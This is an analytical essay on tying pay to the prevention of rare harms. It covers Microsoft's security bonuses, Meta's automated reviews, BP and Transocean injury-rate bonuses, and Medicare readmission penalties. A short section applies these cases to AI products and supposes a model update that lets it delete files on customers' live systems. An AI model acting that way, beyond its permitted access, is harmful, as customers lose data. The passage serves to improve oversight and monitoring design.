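In 2024, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review and tied part of senior leaders' pay to it. Unlike Amazon's temporary checks, the rule covered all employees and had no end date. It concerns break-ins to software and cloud services, not harmful chatbot answers, but the problem is similar because serious intrusions are rare and often discovered long after the decisions that allowed them. Microsoft publishes the weights, scores and amounts for its top executives, so readers can work out how strong the incentive was.

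### Two intrusions and a government report

In 2023 a Chinese hacking group known as Storm-0558 broke into the email of senior American officials. It had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign proof that somebody had logged in, so it could forge that proof. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts at the US Department of Homeland Security, investigated and concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

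The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it long before the attack. According to the board, the company stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after its manual procedure for replacing them contributed to a major cloud outage. An old key, unlike an outage, does no visible harm until someone steals it. In this case, the pressure to keep a service running, which Google's error budget is designed to strengthen, worked against security.

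Microsoft disclosed the second intrusion in January 2024. A Russian group that it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken in through an old test account without multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. In March the company admitted that the attack was still "ongoing" (Fortune, 2024).

The Review Board suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until its security had substantially improved, which is close to what happens when a service exceeds its error budget. It also thought customers would benefit if the chief executive and directors addressed the security culture directly, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's 2024 Pay Reaches $79M, Up 63% YOY*.

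### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft began the company-wide Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024 with goals in six areas, from protecting logins to fixing flaws faster. In *Security above all else*, the company promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on "our progress in meeting our security plans and milestones". That part of their pay would depend on whether they carried out the plans, not directly on whether intruders got in.

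There is a good argument for that choice, because executives control their plans much better than they control foreign intelligence services, and a penalty for each intrusion would depend heavily on luck. But executives also have a large say in what the plans contain, and a plan can leave out the weakness that attackers use next.

From August 2024, Microsoft also required every employee to record a security priority for their performance review. Its *Securing our future* (2024) describes this as a way to hold employees and managers accountable and to "celebrate impact". According to NBC Los Angeles, the company also began considering security contributions when setting rank-and-file employees' pay.

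Including security in every employee's review gives engineers credit for removing old weaknesses, as an error budget can. But most employees have little influence over whether hackers get in. A recruiter or a salesperson can complete the training and report suspicious emails, and may have nothing else to list in their review. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how often employees have been denied a promotion or a bonus because of a poor security record.

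Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers for its engineering divisions. They and the engineering teams are "collectively responsible" for overseeing the initiative and managing risks. Senior leaders review progress every week, and the board of directors reviews it every quarter. An engineer with a concern therefore has a named person to take it to, which X's safety staff lacked when they tried to warn xAI about Grok. Neither announcement mentions these officers having the power to stop a release.

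### How much pay depended on security

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so fiscal 2024 included the Review Board's report and the disclosure of both intrusions. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, published in October 2024, shows that chief executive Satya Nadella had earned a cash bonus of $10.66 million for that year under the company's pay formula. The directors had scored his operational performance at 151.67% of target and counted "reaffirming security as the top priority" in his favour.

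Nadella asked the directors to depart from the formula and reduce his bonus to reflect his personal accountability for the speed of change that security required. They agreed to $5.2 million but insisted that he had shown exceptional leadership. The other four executives in the filing received their bonuses in full, including Brad Smith, the company's president, whom the filing credits with a key role in developing the Secure Future Initiative.

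Microsoft began formally linking pay to security in fiscal 2025, when security accounted for 10% of Nadella's bonus and 16.67% of the other named executives' bonuses. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) reports the first results.

| Nadella's pay | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial score (70% of bonus) | 138.08% | 117.00% |
| Operational score (30% of bonus) | 151.67% | 151.67% |
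| Security score within the operational part | no such category | 140% |
| Bonus under the formula | $10.66 million | $9.56 million |
| Bonus paid | $5.2 million | $9.56 million |
| Target value of stock award | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total reported pay | $79.1 million | about $96.4 million |

Security was the lowest of Nadella's three operational scores in fiscal 2025, but still well above target. Adding security as a category did not change the operational average, because a higher score for culture offset the lower one for security.

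Security accounted for a small part of Nadella's pay. His salary was $2.5 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and his target bonus was three times that, or $7.5 million. The security portion of the bonus was therefore worth $750,000 if he met the target exactly and $1.5 million at the maximum score of 200%. His actual score of 140% was worth $1.05 million. At target, his salary, bonus and stock came to $60 million, so the security portion was 1.25% of the total.

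A security score of zero would thus have reduced Nadella's bonus by $1.05 million. The fall in the financial score between the two years reduced it by slightly more, about $1.1 million, although revenue and profit both grew by more than 15% in fiscal 2025.

The formula would also have reduced Nadella's bonus by much less than his own request did. If it had applied in fiscal 2024, with a security score of zero and the other scores unchanged (averaging the two categories that Microsoft later merged), his bonus would have been about $9.5 million, compared with the $5.2 million he accepted. The largest known penalty in this case was therefore voluntary, and another chief executive could have declined to take it.

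Stock awards don't make up for this. Nadella's depended on revenue growth in cloud services, consumer services and Xbox, adjusted for how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. A breach could reduce the award by driving away customers or investors, but Microsoft's shareholders earned a 32% return in fiscal 2024. The company can demand that executives return pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts. A flaw that attackers exploit years later would not by itself meet either condition. Some banks hold back pay in case of such delayed losses.

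The filing gives less information about the people who ship products. It lists only Nadella and the four executives who run finance, sales, marketing, and legal and policy work. The security rule also covers engineering division leaders who belong to the senior leadership team, but the filing doesn't give their scores.

Even a small sum may have some effect, because directors have to discuss security separately when they set the bonus, and a published score can embarrass an executive more than the lost money does. But in fiscal 2025 the category for products and customers had the same 10% weight as security, and Nadella scored 160% in it, partly because Microsoft's Copilot apps had passed 100 million monthly users. The formula rewarded use of an AI product but had no separate category for harm it might cause. Responsible AI appears in the filing under culture, where the directors praised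 Nadella's work on its "innovation and diffusion".

Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million for fiscal 2026. A 5% drop in Xbox content revenue helped lower his cash bonus, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the directors rewarded

The directors gave five main reasons for the security score of 140%. Two were that Nadella had led the Secure Future Initiative, to which Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, and had made measurable progress in all six areas. The other three were a cybersecurity programme with European governments, cooperation with governments on new threats, and help for non-profit organisations, including more than 700 rural hospitals in the United States.

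Most of these reasons describe effort. Helping rural hospitals is useful, but it doesn't show that Microsoft's own products had become harder to break into. Microsoft had already published the figure of 34,000 engineers in September 2024, less than three months into the fiscal year. It was a total since the initiative began, so much of the work had come before the period for which the directors were paying. None of the reasons concerns how many intrusions occurred or how much damage they did.

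The large number of engineers working on security also makes it very hard to judge the effect of the pay rule. If Microsoft's security has improved, the most obvious explanation is that so many people worked on it. The pay rule may have helped keep them on security when other projects needed staff, but Microsoft made both changes at about the same time and across the whole company, so there is no comparison group.

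### Controls in place by July 2026

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time employees had completed mandatory training by July 2026. Microsoft has also reported a nine-point rise in engineers' sentiment about security. But people can finish a course without changing how they write code, and engineers may feel better about security simply because their employer talks about it more.

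Figures on technical controls are more informative, because some of these controls close routes that real attackers have used. By September 2024 Microsoft had automated the creation and replacement of login-signing keys in its public and US government clouds, using special hardware. This directly addressed the weakness behind the Storm-0558 attack. By July 2026 phishing-resistant multifactor authentication protected 99.97% of user-device pairs at the company. Microsoft had also removed 1.4 million unused apps, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources.

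Even very high coverage can leave an attacker a way in. If 0.03% of a million user-device combinations lacked protection, 300 would be exposed, and Midnight Blizzard got in through a single neglected account. How much the remaining gaps matter depends on what an intruder could reach through them, so Microsoft also works on separating its systems from one another.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close to it and twelve as having made significant progress. Its summary mentions "strengthening performance expectations", and the company still calls security a core responsibility of every employee. Neither statement confirms that employees must still record a security priority in their reviews, so the 2024 rule may have continued, changed or lapsed.

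### The SharePoint attacks

In July 2025 attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at hundreds of organisations, including US government agencies. Microsoft had released patches earlier that month, but they hadn't fully fixed the vulnerabilities.

One of the initiative's six areas was supposed to prevent this sort of attack through "comprehensive and timely remediation" of known flaws. But Microsoft's specific commitments under it were to fix serious cloud flaws faster, publish more about cloud flaws and communicate better. The SharePoint attacks hit the version that customers run on their own machines, so the people responsible could have met the published target for fixing cloud flaws quickly while that version failed.

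The timing shows another weakness of annual bonuses. The attacks began days after fiscal 2025 ended on 30 June, so they fell outside the year for which Nadella received 140% on security. The directors could take them into account for fiscal 2026, but they would also have that year's other results to consider.

The attacks show that Microsoft's internal measures could look good while its customers were in danger. They aren't enough to conclude that the initiative failed, because SharePoint contains a lot of old code, well-funded attackers constantly look for flaws in it, and nobody knows how many other intrusions the new controls prevented. An outside investigation like the Review Board's would be a better check than internal measures, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

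### Why finding more flaws proves little

Microsoft also reports that by July 2026 it had dealt with more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software and was patching about 3 million a month in containers, the packages in which much cloud software runs. A reader could take these numbers as proof that Microsoft is diligent or that the software has many flaws.

The number of flaws found depends on how many exist and how thoroughly engineers search. Suppose a product contains 1,000 flaws and engineers find 10% of them in a year, or 100. The next year, better programming cuts the number of flaws to 500, but new AI tools let the engineers find 40% of them, or 200. The count has doubled even though the product is safer. It would also have doubled if the product had 2,000 flaws and the engineers still found 10%.

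AI tools have changed how hard Microsoft looks for security weaknesses. The company has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, settings and network together to find weaknesses that only appear in combination. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of what the system reported, so it raises few false alarms. That figure doesn't show how many weaknesses the system missed. Attackers have similar tools, so even a product with fewer flaws could suffer more break-ins than before.

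Basing bonuses on the number of flaws would be a mistake. Docking executives' pay for every flaw found would give their teams a reason to stop looking, and rewarding executives for every flaw fixed would encourage fixing thousands of trivial ones first. Better measures would include how many flaws attackers exploited before a working patch existed, how long intruders stayed undetected, and how many serious flaws outsiders found that Microsoft's own checks had missed. These measures are imperfect, since some intrusions never come to light, but a team can't improve them just by being busy.

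### Meta gives product teams more of the decision

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned by contrast to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and to users. Human reviewers had previously done these assessments for most new features before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met them. Human review would no longer be automatic, and product teams would have more say in whether to ask for it.

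Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. Microsoft's review rule tries to address the second problem, at least for security. Without such a rule, a team that wants to launch has a reason to describe its feature as harmless, and the AI system relies on that description.

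Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human expertise for new and complicated issues. This could improve the reviews, because if staff no longer had to look at nine out of ten features, they could spend ten times as long on each of the rest. But that works only if Meta keeps the reviewers, and Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation had taken over part of the work.

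It also depends on sorting the features correctly. Suppose a company launches 1,000 features a year and sends 900 through the automatic route. If 2% of those are riskier than their teams said, 18 risky features reach users without specialist review. Spot checks would find some of them, and the company could encourage teams to answer the questionnaire more honestly by counting misleading answers against them in performance reviews.

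## Oil refining and drilling: bonuses for low injury rates missed the risk of explosion

Microsoft's directors mostly rewarded effort because break-ins are rare. Oil companies could more easily count injured workers, and they paid bonuses for keeping that number low. The number looked good at BP's Texas City refinery and at the company that owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the years before explosions at the refinery and the rig killed 26 people in total.

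Most injuries counted in an injury rate come from ordinary accidents, such as falls and cuts. Preventing these accidents, for example with handrails, is called personal safety. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous chemicals, which requires different measures, such as working alarms and well-trained operators.

### Texas City: few injuries in a decaying refinery

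On 23 March 2005 operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people. BP had placed some of the trailers only 121 feet from the vent equipment.

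In its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found years of warning signs. BP set targets to cut the budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the vent to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

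Senior executives learned little of this from BP's reporting system. Refineries had to report deaths, injuries and spills, but not direct measures of process safety. The refining division's report to the chief executive for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and related areas, but left out three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. BP also counted a death the same as an injury when calculating its injury rate. Workers at Texas City earned bonuses for keeping injury rates low, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

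After the explosion, BP commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. Its members included Nancy Leveson, whose method for finding hazards Google's engineers later recommended. The panel found that BP had greatly improved personal safety. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, it also concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety.

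After three accidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, three of the company's own engineers warned in a 2004 article that figures such as days away from work indicate little about process safety. They also wrote that managers' performance contracts had put too much emphasis on short-term cost cuts. One of the three was the process safety manager at Texas City. The CSB found that several managers, including top executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth.

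The refinery had a launch gate that required managers to sign a checklist before a start-up, confirming that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area. The CSB found that nobody had carried out any of the checklist's steps for this start-up.

Like BP, the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), was misled by injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces where those rates were high, and so paid less attention to plants where the main danger was a rare disaster. After the explosion it found 301 violations of its most serious type and fined BP $21 million, a record at the time. The accident itself caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, about 70 times the fine. BP as a company therefore already had a strong financial reason to prevent explosions, but its managers were required to cut budgets.

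The CSB blames many failures for the disaster, including fatigue and poor maintenance, so the bonuses may have contributed only a little. The evidence that the injury rate misled executives is much stronger than the evidence that workers behaved dangerously to earn a bonus.

### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean, was working on a BP well off Louisiana when it exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. Transocean based 25% of its executives' target bonus that year on safety, and its *Form 10-K/A* gives the formula.

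Half of the safety score depended on the rate of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so one death added about 0.005 to the rate, the same as a cut that needed stitches. All nine deaths together raised the rate from roughly 0.70 to 0.74, which was still lower than the year before.

The other half depended on how serious each incident could have been, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The company scored dropped objects by their weight and the height of the fall. This improved on counting injuries, because a near miss could score highly. But it gave 31 trivial injuries more weight than a death. Managers of the rig where an incident happened also proposed its score, subject to review by the company, and unreported near misses added nothing.

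The incidents in 2010 totaled 7,133 points. Even if Transocean counted the explosion as nine separate deaths, they added only 270 points, less than 4% of the total. On that assumption, and with everything else unchanged, this half of the safety bonus would have fallen to zero only after about 70 more deaths.

| Year | Injuries per 200,000 hours | Potential severity score | Employee deaths | Safety bonus paid to executives, as a share of target |
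|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 | 0% |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | 0% |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | 67.4% |

(The severity score for 2008 uses the method that Transocean adopted in 2009. The company originally reported 34.0.)

Both measures improved every year while deaths rose. The formula would have paid executives 115% of their target for safety in 2010. The directors followed a recommendation from Steven Newman, the chief executive, to set the injury half to zero because of the deaths, but they paid the severity half in full. The cut cost Newman roughly $100,000. In February 2011 the directors raised his salary by $200,000, to $1.1 million, partly based on what other companies paid.

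Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) ridiculed the claim and reported that five executives had received bonuses totalling $898,282. The National Wildlife Federation (2011) pointed out that the company apologised for wording that "may have been insensitive", but not for the bonuses. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that the executives then promised their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Transocean Execs Give Up Fraction of Their Bonuses* (2011) puts the gift at about $250,000. The safety portion was larger, at about 38% of the bonuses, or some $340,000, because the executives had earned nothing for financial targets that year.

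Staff at the US securities regulator asked how Transocean had calculated its safety figures, and why it had paid a safety bonus in 2010 after withholding one in the two previous years. Correspondence from Transocean (2011) shows that the company agreed to amend its filing. Transocean kept safety at 25% of the target bonus for 2011.

After four deaths in 2009, the directors had already tried a much harsher penalty. They cancelled the executives' bonuses altogether, partly to strengthen the incentive to prevent further deaths. The rig exploded the next year. One accident doesn't prove that the penalty was useless, but executives couldn't tell which rig was in danger from a penalty for past deaths or from the injury rate.

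### BP's quarter of bonuses for safety alone

In October 2010 BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, told staff that safety would be the only basis for their fourth-quarter bonuses. *BP to base bonuses on safety* (Censky, 2010) reports that bonuses for the first three quarters also depended on operational and financial goals. According to CBS News, the new criterion applied to BP's operating businesses and included compliance and the management of operational risk, so it was broader than an injury count. The reports don't explain how BP would score these.

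Three months is too short to judge whether people are preventing disasters. If BP had one disaster every five years, the chance of one in any quarter would be about 5%, so most quarters would look safe even if people worked carelessly.

The rule makes more sense as a way to remove the reward for production. Dudley told Fortune, in *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011), that nobody should have to choose between driving for performance and safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports removing that reward. But the reward was due to return in January unless BP changed it, and Dudley promised only to review the company's longer-term rewards. BP doesn't appear to have published any estimate of the rule's effect that quarter. Dudley also created a safety division with broad powers, which could outlast the three-month bonus.

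### Whether injury bonuses lead workers to hide injuries

A bonus for few reported injuries rewards both preventing injuries and not reporting them. Suppose a factory has 20 injuries a year and workers report 18 of them. After the factory introduces a bonus, reports fall to 12. Injuries may have fallen to about 13, with workers reporting the same share as before, or there may still be 20, with workers hiding eight. The reported injury rate is the same in both cases.

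GAO looked for evidence on this in American studies published between 2001 and 2011. It found 26 sound studies of workplace safety, of which six evaluated incentive programmes and only two examined their effect on reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' perceptions of reporting. Only one, a survey of nurses in two states, covered rewards for low injury rates, while the other covered rewards for safe behaviour.

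Three of the six studies found that injury rates fell under incentive programmes, but could not show how much of the fall came from people hiding injuries. Two of them also did not distinguish rewards for low injury rates from rewards for safe behaviour. A 2002 study by Hinze did, and found that rewarding safe behaviour reduced injuries while rewarding low rates had no effect.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials. Several thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting, especially if the reward was large, the injury was easy to hide, or a whole team would lose its bonus because of one report. Joint responsibility of this kind gives everyone on the team a reason to press an injured colleague to keep quiet.

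The best evidence that workers hide injuries comes from Morantz and Mas (2008), a study of a large retail chain that drug-tested workers after accidents. It found signs that the tests discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to conceal. A broken leg is much harder to hide, so a company can be more suspicious of a falling injury rate if only the minor injuries have disappeared.

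OSHA's audits found that injury records are often wrong, but they didn't show that bonuses caused the errors. By October 2011, OSHA had checked 264 workplaces, and almost half had errors that would have affected the rate it used to choose sites for inspection. The most common mistakes were minor, such as a wrong number of days off work, and the workplaces weren't a representative sample.

GAO surveyed 1,000 manufacturing sites, received 663 replies, and estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded low injury rates in 2010, while 14% rewarded safe behaviour. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rate rewarded low rates, compared with 13% of the others. Companies, like their workers, can therefore have a financial reason to want a low injury rate.

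### The regulator's change of position

In 2016 OSHA issued a rule that banned employers from retaliating against workers who report injuries. In explaining the rule, OSHA treated safety bonuses as generally suspect, according to *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018) by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises employers.

OSHA softened its position in October 2018 without changing the rule. Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, told the agency's regional offices that employers may always reward workers for reporting hazards or near misses. They may also withhold a bonus after an injury if they have taken adequate precautions to ensure that workers feel free to report. A written promise not to retaliate may not be enough, particularly if the bonus is large. Stille suggests that employers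 also reward workers who find unsafe conditions, train all workers in their right to report, and check how willing they are to report injuries.

Safety bonuses have a reasonable defence. Stille argues that many employers use them to promote safety, and BP's experience suggests that people pay attention to a number their company cares about. Personal safety is worth improving for its own sake. GAO found that how an employer manages safety overall affects reporting more than any single programme does, so an injury bonus may do little damage where people already speak openly. But the CSB found that some workers at Texas City feared retaliation for reporting problems, and a bonus for low injury rates gave them another reason to say nothing.

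### Paying for prevention

An employer can avoid some of these problems by rewarding preventive work. Small prizes also give people less reason to cheat. OSHA's examples include T-shirts for members of safety committees and small rewards for safety suggestions, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012).

To monitor process safety, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests tracking near misses, how quickly a plant completes safety repairs and other fixes, and what share of its instruments it tests on time. Texas City would have done badly on such measures while its injury rate looked good. A 2004 audit found that 20% of open process safety tasks were overdue. Before the fatal start-up, workers had reported faults in the tower's level gauge and a pressure valve. In earlier years, the vent stack had eight serious releases and liquid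 in the tower rose too high during most start-ups, but neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, investigated them.

These measures are also less noisy than a count of disasters. An explosion might happen once in decades, but overfilling a tower was almost routine, so managers could have seen within a few start-ups whether a change was working.

People can game preventive measures too. Staff at Texas City marked safety requirements as met when they weren't, so an independent inspector needs to check the equipment as well as the paperwork. Counts of near misses are hard to interpret because a rise may mean either more danger or more honest reporting. A company should reward people for reporting near misses and investigate the causes, but it shouldn't pay anyone for keeping the count low.

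In March 2025, twenty years after the explosion, the CSB found that chemical plants had made significant progress in safety. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* lists safer placement of trailers and a standard on worker fatigue among the improvements. These measures address causes of harm before anyone is hurt and don't depend on bonuses.

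### The equivalent mistake with an AI product

An AI company would repeat BP's mistake if it paid a deployment team for reducing common failures, such as rude or inaccurate replies, and took the result as evidence that the product couldn't do serious damage. Suppose an update halves the number of rude replies but also lets the model delete files on customers' live systems. The team's score improves even though the product has become more dangerous. Working backups and limits on the model's access protect customers from losing important files, but counting rude replies doesn't show whether either is in place.

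Combining all incidents in one safety score doesn't solve this if the weights resemble Transocean's. If a rude reply counts as 1 and a death the chatbot contributed to counts as 30, a team can offset the death in its score by preventing 30 rude replies.

Paying the team for having few reported incidents would be worse. Its members are often the first to learn of a problem and may help decide how serious it is, so they could keep their bonus by calling a dangerous answer a "quality issue".

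The earlier cases suggest better things to measure. OpenAI could have recorded whether anyone had investigated its testers' objections before the April 2025 launch, and Amazon could count how many changes reach live systems without the required approval. A developer could also plant harmful conversations among real ones, without telling the team which they are, and measure how many the team's monitoring catches. If the monitoring misses half, the developer learns this before a user is harmed and can reward the team for fixing the problem.

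## Hospitals: penalties for what happens after the patient goes home

Since October 2012 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, has cut its payments to hospitals if too many of their patients are back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. The penalty depends on what happens after patients go home, whereas oil companies counted injuries at their own sites. Medicare has billing records for millions of hospital stays, so researchers have tested the effects far more thoroughly than anyone could at Amazon or BP.

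### How Medicare sets the penalty

Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists three later additions in *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, hip and knee replacements, and heart bypass surgery. Almost any unplanned readmission within 30 days counts, whatever the cause. According to *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* (2019), the hospital that discharged the patient bears the penalty even if the patient returns to a different one.

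Some patients are more likely to return than others, so CMS adjusts for risk. It uses each patient's age, sex and recorded illnesses to estimate what the readmission rate would have been for the same patients at an average hospital. It then divides the hospital's rate by this expected rate, so a ratio of 1.10 means 10% more readmissions than expected. A hospital loses money for each condition where its ratio is above the median for hospitals with a similar share of poor patients.

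Suppose a hospital receives $100 million a year from Medicare and the median ratio in its group is 1.00.

| | Heart failure | Hip and knee replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 400 |
| Medicare's payment per stay | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected readmissions | 80 | 16 |
| The hospital's readmissions | 88 | 24 |
| Ratio | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Penalty | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Penalty per extra readmission | $50,000 | $250,000 |

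The penalty is the total the hospital is paid for the condition, here $4 million, multiplied by how far the ratio exceeds the median. Each extra readmission therefore costs the price of one stay divided by the expected rate, which is five times the price at a rate of 20% and 25 times at 4%. *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives similar real figures of almost five times for heart failure and over 20 times for hips and knees. MedPAC thinks the penalty per extra readmission is too high.

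The two penalties in the example total 2.4% of the hospital's Medicare payments. The maximum is 3%, and once a hospital reaches it, further readmissions don't add to the penalty. Few hospitals are penalized that much. In fiscal 2018 the average penalty was $217,000, and only about 6% of penalized hospitals lost 2% or more of their Medicare payments.

Chance also affects readmissions. With 400 patients and a 20% risk, it typically moves the number by about eight either way, which is as large as the whole excess for heart failure in the example. CMS reduces this noise by using three years of data, but that delays the penalty. The first penalties depended on patients discharged between July 2008 and June 2011, and more than half of that period had passed before Congress created the programme.

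About 80% of hospitals have a penalty for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from 78% the year before (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). The total is 2,334 hospitals (Scheetz, 2026, *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*). The increase doesn't show that care got worse. A hospital pays if its readmissions are above the median for any one of six conditions, and if these were independent coin tosses, 98% of hospitals would pay. Because the median moves with the group, every hospital could improve and just as many would still pay. MedPAC has suggested a fixed target instead.

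### How much of the fall in readmissions was real

Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, followed 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. The adjusted readmission rate fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for the first three conditions the programme covered, and from 15.3% to 13.1% for conditions outside it. For the three conditions, the monthly decline grew from 0.017 percentage points before the law to 0.103 points after it, then slowed to 0.005 points when the penalties began in October 2012.

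Readmissions thus fell fastest before any hospital had lost money. Hospitals may have been preparing, since patients they discharged in those years would count towards later penalties. But hospitals also began recording more illnesses per patient at the same time, which raises the expected number of readmissions used in risk adjustment. If 20 of 100 patients return in each of two years, but fuller records raise the expected number from 20 to 22, the adjusted rate falls from 20% to about 18% even though patients are no better off.

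Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63% of the reported reduction in readmissions to the way hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Hospital readmission reduction*. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, traced the increase in coded diagnoses to a new electronic billing form rather than to gaming. The old form had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and 81% of stays listed that many in November 2010. CMS then introduced a form with room for 25, and by January 2011, 70% of stays listed eleven or more.

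When Ody and colleagues used only the first nine diagnoses throughout, the extra decline in readmissions after the law shrank by 48%, leaving a fall of 1.35 percentage points over 30 months beyond the earlier trend. Readmissions fell by a similar proportion for conditions and hospitals outside the programme, so either the programme had no effect or it reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested. The second is plausible because a hospital that starts telephoning its heart patients after discharge may well telephone its other patients too.

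Other comparisons give little evidence that the financial penalties reduced readmissions. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* (2021) reports that hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients, which presumably had more to lose, didn't improve more than others. Readmissions after heart attacks and heart failure also fell among people aged 40 to 64, whom the programme didn't cover, according to *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* (2021).

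MedPAC is more favourable to the programme. Most hospital administrators in a survey it cites said the penalties had a "great impact" on their efforts. The unadjusted readmission rate, which doesn't depend on recorded illnesses, also fell, from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016 across all conditions. (MedPAC first reported 15.0% because it had left out readmissions after the end of the fiscal year.) The unadjusted figures are good evidence that some of the fall was real, but they can't show that the penalties caused it.

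### Returns that don't count

A hospital can keep a patient "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care even if the patient spends the night in an ordinary ward. If the hospital bills either the first stay or the return as observation, the penalty programme doesn't count a readmission (*Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, 2023). An observation stay can seem the same to the patient as an inpatient stay, although the bill is different.

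Zuckerman and colleagues found that the share of patients with the three conditions who had an observation stay within 30 days rose from 2.6% to 4.7% during these years. But hospitals that used observation more didn't reduce readmissions more, and the researchers concluded that reclassification didn't explain the fall.

*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (2022) reaches a different conclusion from Zuckerman and colleagues, who counted observation stays only as possible returns. It also counts them as possible first stays. Across 8.9 million hospitalisations, this wider count reduced the measured fall in readmissions from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66, and the link between the programme and lower readmissions disappeared.

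Hospitals may not have placed returning patients under observation to avoid penalties. MedPAC found that observation also increased among patients who hadn't recently been in hospital, perhaps because auditors had begun challenging short admissions in 2010. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program On Readmission And Observation* (2018) describes a direct test for heart failure. A hospital trying to avoid the penalty would have reason to use observation for patients who returned just before the 30-day limit, but not just after it. Overall, the researchers found no evidence of such a shift. The measure therefore seems to have missed many returns without much deliberate cheating.

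### Whether fewer readmissions meant more deaths

A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so a hospital that wrongly turns people away could improve its score. Gupta, Allen and colleagues studied 115,245 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* (2018). Adjusted readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% after penalties began, while deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6% within 30 days and from 31.3% to 36.3% within a year.

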